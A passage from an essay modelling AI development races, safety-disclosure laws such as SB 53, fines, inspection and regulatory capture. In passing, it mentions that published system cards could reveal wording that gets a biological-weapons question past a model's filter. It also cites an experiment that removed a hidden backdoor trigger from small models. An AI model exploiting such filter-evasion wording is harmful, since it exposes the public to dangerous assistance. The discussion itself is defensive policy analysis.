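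Consider two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, and suppose first that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. A team that cut its safety level to 0.9 would win about 55% of the time but succeed in only nine-tenths of those cases, or 49% overall. Because this is slightly worse than 50%, both teams stay completely safe. With n teams, the safety level is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

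If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a strong team can take precautions because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one is tempted to take risks. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. In this example, that is half its capability. The stronger team still wins, and its safety level averages two-thirds, so the chance of disaster is one in three.

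If everyone's capability is public, the gap between the top two teams determines the danger. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team could overtake it by choosing just under 0.3, and would prefer a 30% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, where the second team could overtake it only by abandoning all precautions, which would make a disaster certain. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, up to 1. A gap of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster, and the average chance over all possible gaps is 42%.

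The formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When capabilities are private, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. This quickly becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens. When capabilities are public, danger requires only that the top two teams be close in capability. Doubling µ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the private risk by three-quarters but the public risk by less than half. Public knowledge is still safer than private knowledge in the third row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less.

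### When a small lead does not decide the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They describe two states racing for a dangerous military technology, with nearly the same choices and payoffs, but the side with the lower score can still win. If one side's score is d higher, its chance of winning is

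1 / (1 + e^(−m × d)),

where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, and 88% of the time if m is 10.

When m is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains a team little, so both sides are safer. Public knowledge then does more good than harm, because a side that knows it is far behind has little reason to gamble. If it only suspects it is behind, it may gamble against a rival that is barely ahead or even trailing. In an example with high enmity and capabilities of up to 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At that value, a team with a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time.

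The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the harm that secrecy can do. The Soviet Union boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind, but by 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. They also argue that information can speed up a race, as when the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind. They chose both episodes to illustrate their model, not to test it.

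Frontier AI has features of both cases. Customers use several companies' models at once, so a lead of a few months does not usually decide the market. But a developer will treat even a small lead as decisive if it believes that the first company to automate AI research will pull ahead permanently. The model's results depend on what the competitors believe, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded excitement about rapid progress could itself make a race more dangerous.

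The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster also fits frontier AI poorly, since every frontier developer releases models. In an extension where the loser's precautions matter too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution while the other's carelessness can still cause a disaster. The safety level can fall by half if the two sides' precautions count equally, enmity is complete, and neither side knows its own capability.

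### Publishing how careful a developer is

In both race models, only capability becomes public, and a team cannot change its capability. Each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing its rival's choice. A document describing a developer's tests and safeguards instead shows rivals how the developer has chosen to behave. This information can make a race safer if the developers compete repeatedly and can respond to one another.

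Suppose two developers each earn 10 a year when both are careful and 6 when both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 14 and the careful one earns 4. Each counts next year's profit at 80% of this year's. Each also stays careful until it learns that the other has not been, and then cuts corners for good. A developer that cheats gains 4 a year while nobody notices and loses 4 a year afterwards. Write d for the discount factor of 0.8, L for the number of years before rivals find out, G for the yearly gain and K for the later yearly loss. Both stay careful if

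d^L ≥ G / (G + K).

The right-hand side here is 0.5. The left-hand side is 0.51 after three years and 0.41 after four, so developers stay cautious if rivals learn of a breach within three years, but not if it takes four. Publication helps by shortening this delay, as long as what the developers publish is true.

Several recent models reach similar conclusions. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, finds that competitors can sustain a promise to delay risky releases if others can observe the promise and detect a breach. The paper is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed, but its logic is standard. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race is static, so it does not address whether firms can observe and respond to one another. In its own model, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only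 if its rivals did. If firms cannot observe one another well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) complicates the distinction between capability and care. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance at every moment, while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each may hold back if it can see that the other is doing so. But if new capabilities stay hidden until release, a firm can build a large lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to abandon restraint. Publishing capabilities therefore makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it can increase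 the danger. The results differ because capability here is the sum of a firm's past speeds, so it is evidence of whether the firm has held back.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants based their choices partly on their opponent's past choices and partly on who was ahead. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which is a reason to doubt that a weak developer will relax when it learns how far behind it is. The response to past behaviour can also work against safety, because a developer that publishes a thin safety framework gives its rivals an excuse to cut back. However, the participants were playing an abstract game, not managing a company.

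Evidence from developers is mostly anecdotal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, argues that announcements of breakthroughs push competitors to release early and shorten their safety evaluations. Qi cites OpenAI's internal "Code Red" of December 2025, which followed reports that Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important benchmarks. No safety law had required Google to publish those scores. Companies advertise good capability results without being required to, so rivals probably learn more from a disclosure law about how much care each developer takes than about its capabilities.

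The American laws fit this distinction fairly well. Safety frameworks are mainly about care. Transparency reports also contain capability results, but only for models about to go on sale, which competitors can soon test for themselves. News of a powerful model still in internal use would be more likely to provoke a race, and the three states have summaries of the risks from internal use sent to officials rather than the public. Fudenberg and Koh's result shows the drawback of this secrecy, since rivals cannot tell whether a developer that claims to be holding back really is.

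The two kinds of information are hard to separate completely. A developer that announces it has switched on its strictest safeguards also reveals that its model has passed the threshold for them.

### Safety methods that spread to rivals

A developer that describes a new safeguard may enable its competitors to copy it. Economists call this a knowledge spillover, a benefit of one firm's research that other firms receive without paying. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such spillovers by requiring each frontier developer to release a small model trained like its large one, so that outside researchers can develop safety methods on it. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers found an adjustment that removed a hidden harmful behaviour from a small model, then transferred the adjustment to two larger ones. In the larger models, the trigger for that behaviour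 went from working nearly 100% of the time to less than 5%. This is only modest support for the claim that methods carry over to the largest systems, because all these models were tiny by frontier standards and the paper's authors work for an AI company, Martian.

Spillovers improve safety once a method exists, but they can weaken the incentive to develop it. Suppose there are four developers, and a new safeguard costs 30 to develop. It is worth 20 to a developer that uses it, plus another 15 if the other three do not have it, because customers prefer the safer product. A developer that can keep the method secret gains 35, which exceeds the cost, so it develops the safeguard. If it must publish the method, it gains only 20 and does not develop it.

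But the publisher may also benefit from its rivals' safety. An accident at one company could bring lawsuits, strict rules and lost customers for all of them. If each of the three rivals adopts the safeguard and this reduces the publisher's expected losses by 4 per rival, publication saves it 12. It then gains 32 in total and still develops the method, which all four companies use. Without a duty to publish, it would have kept the safeguard secret and earned 35. A developer with only three rivals can recover more of the value of a safer industry than one among hundreds could.

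Current laws are unlikely to have either effect on a large scale, because the descriptions they require do not have to explain how to build a safeguard.

A leader may also want to share some discoveries with a laggard if the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. *The IAEA Solution* analyses such pacts. If a law had already made the leader publish those discoveries, the leader would have less to offer.

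### Detail that helps imitators and attackers

Technical detail that lets outsiders check a claim can also help a competitor catch up. A full account of the prompts and tools a developer used to get its model to complete a difficult task might save a rival months of experiments. In Armstrong and colleagues' public case with e = 1, if such help narrowed the gap between the top two teams from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader's safety level would fall by the same amount and the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 60%. More openness can therefore increase risk even if nobody uses the information maliciously.

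Attackers could use published safety details. If a system card explains which wording gets a biological-weapons question past a filter, anyone can try it. A criminal could also compare several companies' test results to decide which model to use. The danger is greater when developers build similar safeguards, as they may if they copy one another's methods, because a trick that works on one model may then work on the rest.

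Much of this harm depends on what developers publish and when. The statement "The model broke into simulated hospital software in 12 of 40 trials" warns hospitals without showing anyone how to do it. A list of the 40 tasks with the successful prompts would help an attacker far more, but the laws let developers redact such material. A developer can also fix a flaw, and warn rivals whose models share it, before telling the public. Upadhyay and colleagues propose similar precautions for the small models, which would be 0.5% to 5% of the size of the originals and would appear one to three months later, after a security check. A delay helps only if the developer can fix the problem in the meantime, so waiting three months would not make it safer to publish basic knowledge about making a pathogen.

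### How an openness mandate can raise prices

A developer that has to disclose more may also change what it charges. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines this using a model with two developers and one deployer, a company that adapts an AI model into a product for the public. The first developer is the only one selling access in period 1, and a competitor arrives in period 2. In the paper, openness means documentation, tools, weights and permissions that make an AI model easier to adapt. Openness attracts more use in period 1 but makes the competitor's model easier to adopt in period 2.

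Experience pulls the other way. The more the deployer works with the first model, the cheaper it becomes to keep using it. Let Q be the deployer's effort on adaptation in period 1, which in this model also equals use of the product, let k be the strength of learning from that use, and let η be openness. The first developer keeps its customer if

k × Q ≥ η.

The developer can charge a low fee in period 1 to build up experience, and recover the money in period 2. A rule that requires full openness makes the competitor so attractive that the deployer will leave in period 2 whatever the first fee was. With no future sales to protect, the developer raises its fee in period 1. The deployer invests less in adaptation in that period, although the model is now easier to adapt. In period 2, the deployer gains because moving to the competitor is cheaper. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness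 trap" if the loss in period 1 exceeds the gain in period 2.

The formulas, with the parameter values the paper uses to illustrate the trap, give these ranges:

| Strength of learning, k | What the developer does without a mandate | Effect of full openness on welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.192 | High fee, full openness, loses the customer | None |
| 0.192 to 0.237 | High fee, restricted openness, keeps the customer | Gain |
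| 0.237 to 0.257 | Low fee, somewhat restricted openness, keeps the customer | Gain |
| 0.257 to 0.267 | Same | Loss |

At k = 0.26, the mandate cuts the deployer's effort in period 1 from 5.4 to 3.1 and raises it in period 2 from 13.6 to 14.1. Welfare falls from about 159 to 154. With these figures, the loss region covers only about 4% of the range of k that the model allows. Other values would widen or remove it. It can also disappear if the deployer's experience is partly useful with the competitor's model, or if the published material helps the competitor less.

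Safety documents are far from full openness in this sense. A list of risk thresholds barely helps a deployer adapt a rival's model, so the trap is a stronger objection to compulsory release of weights or technical tools than to SB 53. Xu and colleagues also leave safety benefits out of their welfare figures. But their model does show that estimates of a mandate's effects should allow for price changes.

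### Danish concrete and coordination on caution

In October 1993, Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices that 18 concrete plants actually charged, hoping to lower prices by letting builders shop around. A few firms dominated each local market, since a lorry can carry wet concrete only about twenty miles. They had posted similar list prices and given customers secret discounts, typically of a quarter or more. According to *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997), average prices of the published grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%.

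Prices probably rose because publication exposed discounts to competitors as well as customers. A firm that cuts its price in secret can win business, but if its rivals soon see the cut and match it, the firm earns less on each sale. Albaek and colleagues considered whether demand or costs could explain the rise instead. Construction was recovering, but concrete production was still below its 1991 level and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Wages were flat and cement had become cheaper. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all the local competitors. The authority officially ended publication in December 1996.

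AI developers could use disclosures in a similar way. If they published planned release dates and capability targets, each could see when it could safely delay an improvement and keep selling an old model at a high price. Safety frameworks do not contain prices, but a shared promise to slow down might still protect the leading companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics raised this objection after Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for companies to "pace the frontier", and the heads of several competitors supported him.

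Coordination on caution differs from coordination on price because it may mainly benefit people who are neither developers nor customers. Suppose that under a joint delay customers lose 20 because improvements arrive late, developers gain 5 in profits, and other people are spared 50 in expected harm. Welfare rises by 35, and the higher profits are no reason to object. If the delay prevents only 10 in harm, welfare falls by 5 and critics are right to object to the coordination.

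Developers left to themselves would agree only to as much caution as benefits them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, suppose each firm's profits grow by 20% a year if both race at full speed, and by 10% if both slow to the pace of safety research, which advances half as fast. If racing brings a constant risk of disaster, both firms earn more by slowing down together only when that risk exceeds about 10% a year. At 5% they would rather race, even if they trusted each other completely, because they count only their own lost profits. The public might find a risk of 0.1% unacceptable. Publication can help developers keep an agreement they want, but it does not make them want one strict enough to protect everyone else.

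## When disclosure and government enforcement replace or strengthen each other

Customers and competitors do not give frontier developers enough reason to protect third parties. A government can give them enough reason by fining those that run excessive risks, but it can fine only the violations that someone discovers. Published safety documents may help officials discover violations, or they may contain only what an inspector with access to the developer's records would have seen anyway.

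In the simplest model, publication makes large fines more effective and inspection less necessary. Because there are only four or five frontier developers, a capable government could inspect them all, and would then hardly need public documents to find violations. Publication matters more if officials lack the expertise or the will to act, provided outsiders can act on violations themselves.

### A safeguard that costs $300 million

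Disclosure and enforcement are complements if adding disclosure brings a larger welfare gain with enforcement than without it, and substitutes if it brings a smaller one. Both gains depend on how the developer responds. Write S for what it saves by dropping a safeguard, p for the detection probability, F for the penalty and L for the expected loss of business. The developer drops the safeguard when

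S > p × F + L.

Suppose the safeguard costs $300 million a year and prevents $1 billion in expected harm to other people, so keeping it raises welfare by $700 million. The law fines the developer for dropping it, but the fine itself only moves money from the developer to the state.

Officials working alone would discover a missing safeguard with probability 0.1, and published test results would raise that to 0.5. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, the expected fine is $100,000 without publication and $500,000 with it, and the developer drops the safeguard either way. For a developer with $40 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion. The expected fine is then $120 million without publication and $600 million with it, so the developer keeps the safeguard only with publication. Publication is worth nothing when the fine is small and $700 million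 when it is large, so publication and large fines are complements.

Under different facts, disclosure and enforcement are substitutes because either policy prevents the harm by itself. If inspectors can read the developer's records and discover a missing safeguard half the time without any publication, the large fine is enough to keep the safeguard in place. If there are no inspectors, but publication has a 0.8 chance of causing a scandal that costs the developer $400 million in business, the expected loss of $320 million is also enough.

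| | Expected loss from dropping the safeguard, without publication | With publication | Welfare gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: $1 million fine | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | 0 |
| Case 1: $1.2 billion fine | $120 million | $600 million | $700 million |
| Case 2: no inspectors | 0 | $320 million | $700 million |
| Case 2: inspectors and $1.2 billion fine | $600 million | $920 million | 0 |

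The first result holds only for fines between $600 million and $3 billion, the range in which publication changes the developer's choice. A smaller fine would not deter the developer even at a detection probability of 0.5, and a larger one would deter it even at 0.1. Raising the fine from $1 million to $1.2 billion would therefore make publication useful, but raising it further to $4 billion would make publication redundant.

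In an industry of thousands of firms, each would save a different amount by breaking the rules, so each increase in the expected fine would change the behaviour of a few more firms. With four or five frontier AI developers, the same increase might change the behaviour of two of them or of none, so the effect of a disclosure law is hard to predict from averages in other industries.

### Fines and inspections

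Enforcement consists of finding violations and punishing them, and publication affects the two differently. Let inspectors discover a missing safeguard with probability i, and let readers of the published documents discover it with probability q, independently of the inspectors. The chance that at least one of them does is i + q × (1 − i), so publication raises the expected fine by

q × (1 − i) × F.

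The amount that publication adds to the expected fine grows with the size of the fine and shrinks as inspectors find more of the missing safeguards. If readers would find 40% of missing safeguards and the fine is $1.2 billion, publication adds $480 million when there are no inspectors, $240 million when inspectors find half of the missing safeguards, and $48 million when they find nine in ten. Publication therefore complements penalties and partly replaces inspection.

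Published documents can also strengthen enforcement by making an inspector's work more productive. Under SB 53, the developer's framework contains most of the promises that the Attorney General can enforce, and an official who finds a safeguard missing may have no case unless the developer promised it. But a framework filed confidentially could bind the developer just as well, so this is a stronger argument for written commitments than for publishing them.

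### Lower fines for developers that report themselves

The simple model also leaves out the possibility that violators report themselves to the government. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a government can induce them to do so without weakening deterrence, by setting the fine for those who come forward slightly below what they should expect to pay on average if they stay silent.

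In the example, a developer that doesn't report itself faces a fine of $1.2 billion with probability 0.5, or $600 million on average. If the government charges developers that report themselves $599 million, reporting is cheaper. A developer deciding whether to drop the safeguard faces almost the same expected cost as before, so deterrence hardly changes. But officials no longer have to investigate the developers that report themselves, and they can monitor the others just as closely for less money.

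This argument does not require the public to see the report. Suppose a violation that becomes public costs the developer $400 million in lost business on top of the fine. Staying silent then costs 0.5 × (1,200 + 400), or $800 million on average. If the government keeps self-reports confidential, it can charge up to about $800 million for each. If it publishes them, it can charge only about $400 million, because the developer also loses $400 million in business, but deterrence is the same.

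If the maximum fine is $1 million, however, staying silent costs the developer about $200 million on average, while a published self-report costs it at least $400 million even if the government waives the fine. The developer would therefore report only if the government kept the report confidential, in which case reporting would cost it at most $1 million. This gives a government with weak penalties a reason for confidentiality that a government with strong penalties lacks, although confidentiality also has drawbacks, which a later section weighs.

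Europe's experience with incident reports suggests that the incentive to come forward is weak there as well. According to Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The article calls for stronger incentives to report voluntarily, but it also suggests that developers may be unsure which incidents the duty covers. A reduced fine would not encourage reporting then, because a developer that believes it has broken no rule does not expect a fine.

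### Charges that discourage frank reports

Kaplow and Shavell treat a report as a way of saving officials' time. A report can also protect people directly, as when a town learns that its water is contaminated and stops drinking it. *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* (Evans, Gilpatric and Liu, 2009) argues that a government then cannot fully pursue both less harm and fuller disclosure. Charging firms for the harm they report encourages them to cause less harm, but also to report less of it.

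In their model, a firm chooses how much to pollute and what share of its pollution to report. It pays a charge on every unit it reports. The government audits it with some probability, and it pays a higher penalty on every unit that an audit reveals beyond its report. Audits are imperfect and may find more or less than the true amount. The firm raises its report until

charge = audit probability × penalty × chance that an audit would reveal more than the firm has reported.

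For example, let an audit reveal anything from 20% to 180% of a firm's true pollution, with every figure in between equally likely. The formula then gives these reports:

| Charge per reported unit | Penalty per concealed unit found | Chance of an audit | Share of pollution reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 50% | 84% |
| 4.5 | 10 | 50% | 36% |
| 4.5 | 12 | 50% | 60% |
| 4.5 | 10 | 75% | 84% |

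Increasing the charge by half cuts the reported share from 84% to 36%. More frequent audits or higher penalties for concealment can restore it, but both also make polluting more expensive. If the charge reached 5, the average penalty for a concealed unit, the firm would report nothing.

The best policy depends on how much a report reduces the damage from pollution. If reports do not reduce the damage at all, the government should set the charge so high that nobody reports, and rely only on audits and penalties. If a full report would make the pollution harmless, the charge should be zero, and very few audits are enough to keep reports honest. Between these extremes, Evans and colleagues find that the best charge falls as reports become more useful. They could not establish in general whether the best number of audits rises or falls. More useful reports make audits more useful too, but they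 also reduce the damage from each reported unit of pollution, so there is less to gain from discouraging it.

An AI developer that reports honestly mainly faces lawsuits, lost customers and demands for stricter rules, few of which the government controls. A developer that found a serious flaw could easily lose more by describing it fully than by describing it vaguely and risking SB 53's $1 million fine. The model implies that a legislature that wants more candid system cards should raise the penalty for concealment and pay for more audits.

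It also implies that the law should treat dangers differently depending on whether disclosure helps others protect themselves. If a developer reports that its model can exploit a flaw in hospital software, the hospital can fix the flaw, so the law should avoid punishing the developer for disclosing it. Outsiders can do almost nothing with a report that a model might escape its developer's control, so the case for penalising the danger itself is stronger there. However, the pollution model assumes that the firm knows exactly how much it pollutes. An AI developer may not know how dangerous its model is, and a heavy penalty for concealing results could give it another reason not to investigate.

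### Better detection and less voluntary disclosure

Stronger enforcement can reduce the total information that firms disclose. In *Enforcement and disclosure*, Franke and Simons (2023) model firms that must publish their value if it is below a threshold and may publish it if it is above. As in Dye's model, some firms have no information about their value. A firm that breaks the rule is more likely to be caught the further its value is below the threshold. The worst firms therefore comply, while those just below the threshold risk staying silent, and only the best firms publish voluntarily.

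Among firms that know their value and have a duty to publish it, the share that complies is

1 − 1 / ((1 + r) × q),

where r is the penalty as a multiple of the gain from staying silent, and q, from one half to one, measures how intensively the authorities look. With r at 1 and q at 0.8, about 38% comply. Raising q by a quarter, to 1, increases compliance to 50%. Raising the penalty by a quarter increases it only to 44%. Better detection works better because it affects both whether the firm pays and, through the size of the fine, how much it should expect to pay, and a firm that escapes detection keeps its inflated price.

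When more of the bad firms comply, the firms that remain silent are better on average, and investors pay more for them. Good firms then gain less from disclosing voluntarily, so fewer of them do. In the model, voluntary disclosure falls by more than compliance rises, so fewer firms disclose overall. Prices are still more accurate on average, because the information that enforcement brings out matters more than the information it displaces.

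The same could happen with AI developers that now publish more than any statute requires. If New York's new office gained a reputation for catching developers that hide bad results, customers would worry less about a short system card, and the most careful developer would have less to gain from a long one. The public would lose some detail about the safest models but learn more about the models that worry people. That would probably be a good exchange, though Franke and Simons count only investors' interests.

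### Half-truths and silence

A developer can also publish only its good results, as a company does when it advertises its recycling but not its chemical spills. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell modelled this practice, known as greenwash, in 2011. In their model, a campaign group may audit a company that has published good news, and punishes the company if it finds bad news that was left out.

Suppose a developer has one good test result and one bad one. The developer would be worth 70 if it published only the good result, 55 if it published nothing and 50 if it published both. There is a 0.2 probability of an audit, which would lead to punishment if the developer had published only the good result. If the punishment is 60, the expected loss is 12, so the developer publishes the good result and expects 58. If campaigners get the punishment raised to 100, publishing only the good result is worth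 just 50, so the developer publishes nothing and gets 55. The tougher punishment stops the developer from misleading the public, but the public also loses the only test result it had, which was true.

Companies benefit from staying silent in this example because readers cannot tell whether a silent company has anything to report. Lyon and Maxwell found that auditing works better if companies also adopt environmental management systems, which make them more likely to know their own impacts. Readers then have more reason to suspect a company that says nothing.

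This supports combining a ban on misleading statements with a duty to publish. On its own, SB 53's ban on false statements would give developers a reason to say less about their safety work. The duty to summarise risk assessments makes complete silence unlawful for large developers, and the duty to describe how they assess risk makes it harder for them to claim ignorance. They can still keep the summary brief, and officials would need the power to specify its contents to prevent that.

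### Publishing to keep regulation away

Developers may also disclose to persuade a government that it does not need to regulate. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two firms that compete for an investor's money. Each firm decides in advance how accurate its public reports will be, from no better than a coin toss to completely accurate. Managers dislike sudden changes in funding, so they prefer reports too inaccurate to change the investor's mind.

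Suppose an investment in either firm has a 60% chance of doubling the investor's money and otherwise loses all of it, while a savings account only returns the money. Without further information, the investor prefers the firms because they return an average of 1.2 for every 1 invested. A bad report leads him to choose the savings account only if reports are right more than 60% of the time. A firm whose reports are right 55% of the time can therefore call itself transparent without giving him reason to choose the savings account.

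The government wants better reports and can require them, at a cost. To prevent regulation, firms have to publish enough that it is no longer worth its cost. If full disclosure would be worth 100 to investors and regulation costs 30, firms must provide disclosure worth 70. They have to reveal more when regulation costs less. Suijs and Wielhouwer find that firms provide exactly this minimum when investments are risky. When investments are safer, one firm may disclose everything, and investors are then better off than they would be under regulation.

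The two firms often disclose unequal amounts. When regulation is cheap, they can prevent it only if one publishes much more than the other. The less open firm then avoids regulation because of its competitor's disclosure, so each would like to be the less open one. Suijs and Wielhouwer suggest this is one reason self-regulation fails. In 2007, a former head of the US securities regulator warned hedge funds that if they did not regulate themselves, the government would. They did not become open enough to prevent this, and both the United States and Europe later legislated. Under a similar threat in the early 1990s, companies improved their disclosures about environmental liabilities, but not enough to prevent further rules in 1996.

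Some safety frameworks that AI developers published before any law required them may have served the same purpose, and the large differences between them resemble the uneven outcome in the model. This is only one possible explanation, but if it is right, anything that makes regulation less likely, such as the White House's attempts to limit state AI laws, should make voluntary publication less informative.

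The audience in the model is investors, who judge reports by how much the reports help them earn. A government acting for potential victims of an AI disaster would have to judge whether the published documents reduce the danger to those people. The model's regulator holds back only when regulation would no longer be worth its cost, but a real legislature might settle for publication even when regulation would still be worthwhile. Suppose safety standards would have raised welfare by 40 and publication raises it by 20. If publication persuades the legislature to abandon the standards, welfare is 20 lower than it would have been with the standards alone. This can happen even if the two policies would have strengthened each other had both been in force.

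### Inspecting every developer

Disclosure laws for restaurants and factories make up for a shortage of inspectors. A government that cannot visit ten thousand sites often enough can ask the public to watch them. With only five frontier developers to examine, a government could spend $20 million a year on each. The total of $100 million would be a tenth of the harm that the single safeguard in the example prevents.

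Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal system along these lines. The government would examine each covered developer and assign audits. Developers would choose accredited private verifiers to check, under government supervision, whether the developers follow their frameworks. The verifiers would also carry out further examinations at the government's direction. Every quarter, and after any material change, developers would report confidentially to the federal government on how far they have automated their own AI research.

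If such a system found nine out of ten missing safeguards, publication would add little to detection, as the earlier calculation shows. A government that already examines every developer would also not need safety documents to decide which to inspect first. Publication could still help hospitals prepare for an attack and help voters judge whether the standards are strict enough, but the case for it would rest on those benefits rather than on catching violations.

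Having few developers also helps a government interpret their silence. An inspector of five companies can ask each one whether it has run a particular test, so a developer that is withholding results cannot easily pass for one that has none. However, having few developers makes comparison harder. An official who oversees thousands of factories can tell when one reports unusually little pollution for its size. If five developers use different tests, and perhaps the same weak method, the official may have no reliable standard for recognizing poor performance by any of them.

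### When officials depend on the companies

Inspection works only if inspectors understand what they see and act on it. But officials may come to serve the industry they oversee, which political scientists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, since officials may rely on the companies for technical advice or hope to work for them, and may come to see problems as the companies do.

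Governments may struggle to review frontier AI independently of the companies that build it. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for those companies. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. The White House was then considering a plan for a group of executives and officials to design a system of government review before release. Hatheway criticises the plan, arguing that a group the companies help to set up would not be independent enough to review their models.

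Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay, gives a closer account of the shortage of expertise. Its author previously worked on AI policy in the White House, and a disclaimer states that the essay does not give OpenAI's views. The essay reports that senior officials dismissed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, within days of hiring him. It also says the remaining staff were reportedly under an order to stop work for much of a security crisis that spring. According to the essay, the administration was deciding which models could be released generally while nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. It was also unclear whether the standard being prepared would ever be public.

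This is one critic's account, and it describes officials who were restrictive without a clear standard, which is nearly the opposite of serving the industry. But if both the standard and the test results are secret, outsiders cannot tell a lenient decision from an arbitrary one. Public safety documents can provide the test results. To judge whether officials have failed to act, outsiders also need to know what the rules require.

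When an enforcement agency is captured, how much publication helps depends on what outsiders can do with the published information. Suppose inspectors find 90% of missing safeguards, but their agency is captured half the time and then does nothing. Without publication, a developer that is missing a safeguard pays a penalty in 45% of cases. Readers of its published documents would independently find 40% of missing safeguards. The table compares two arrangements.

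| | Chance of a penalty without publication | With publication | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency always acts | 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| Agency acts half the time; only the agency can penalise | 45% | 47% | 2 points |
| Agency acts half the time; outsiders can impose a penalty themselves | 45% | 67% | 22 points |

If outsiders can only report what they find to the captured agency, publication is worth even less than it is with an honest one. It becomes much more valuable if they have another way to hold the developer accountable. They could sue if the law allowed it, create enough bad publicity to make the developer lose business, or vote the officials out.

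Public disclosure could also help another government act. A prosecutor in New York or an official in Brussels can read a framework that California makes a developer publish and compare it with what the developer told them. They can't do this with a confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services unless the office shares it. Because several governments regulate the same few developers, a company would have to persuade all of them not to act to be safe from enforcement, and public documents make it easier for one government to notice that another has done nothing.

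### The dispute over California's law

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* argues that California's statute, SB 53, is unlikely to control the danger, because the law requires companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. The paper argues that disclosure disciplines companies only when combined with enforcement and performance standards.

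The article scores SB 53 against four principles from a longer list for responsible AI. The law gets two points out of five each for governance, safety and accountability, and one for its treatment of training data, an average of 1.75. The scores are the article's own judgments, and the training data score marks the law down for omitting a subject it was not meant to cover. The article's specific objections are stronger. The law does not define an adequate risk assessment or stop a developer from releasing a model that fails one. According to the article, SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have banned the release of models that failed defined safety tests.

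In the terms of the formal test, the Stanford article treats disclosure and enforcement as strong complements, with disclosure worth very little alone. Its evidence is that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements have not stopped ecological damage, and nutrition labels have not solved obesity. This evidence is thin because it doesn't show what would have happened without disclosure. Financial disclosure also had a well-funded enforcement agency behind it in 2008, so that example is poor evidence about disclosure alone. The second worked case shows how publication could deter a developer without any fine, if enough customers reacted.

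The article's points about penalties are stronger. It warns that a $1 million fine may be trivial for these companies, and the first worked case supports this, since better detection achieves nothing when the fine is that small. It also notes that injured people cannot sue under SB 53 and must rely on an Attorney General who has hundreds of other priorities. Publication gives outsiders evidence, but only the Attorney General's office can impose a penalty. If that office is overworked, the effect is the same as that of a captured office in the table above.

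Larger fines alone would not solve the problem, because a developer that never promised the $300 million safeguard can drop it without being fined. A developer drafting its framework would weigh the goodwill a promise brings against the expected fine for breaking it. If the fine rose from $1 million to $1.2 billion, a cautious lawyer might well advise the developer to promise less. A minimum standard would require the safeguard whether or not the developer had promised it. This is the best argument for the article's view that disclosure needs performance standards as well as penalties, though it assumes that a legislature knows which safeguards to require.

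### A simulation of the AI market

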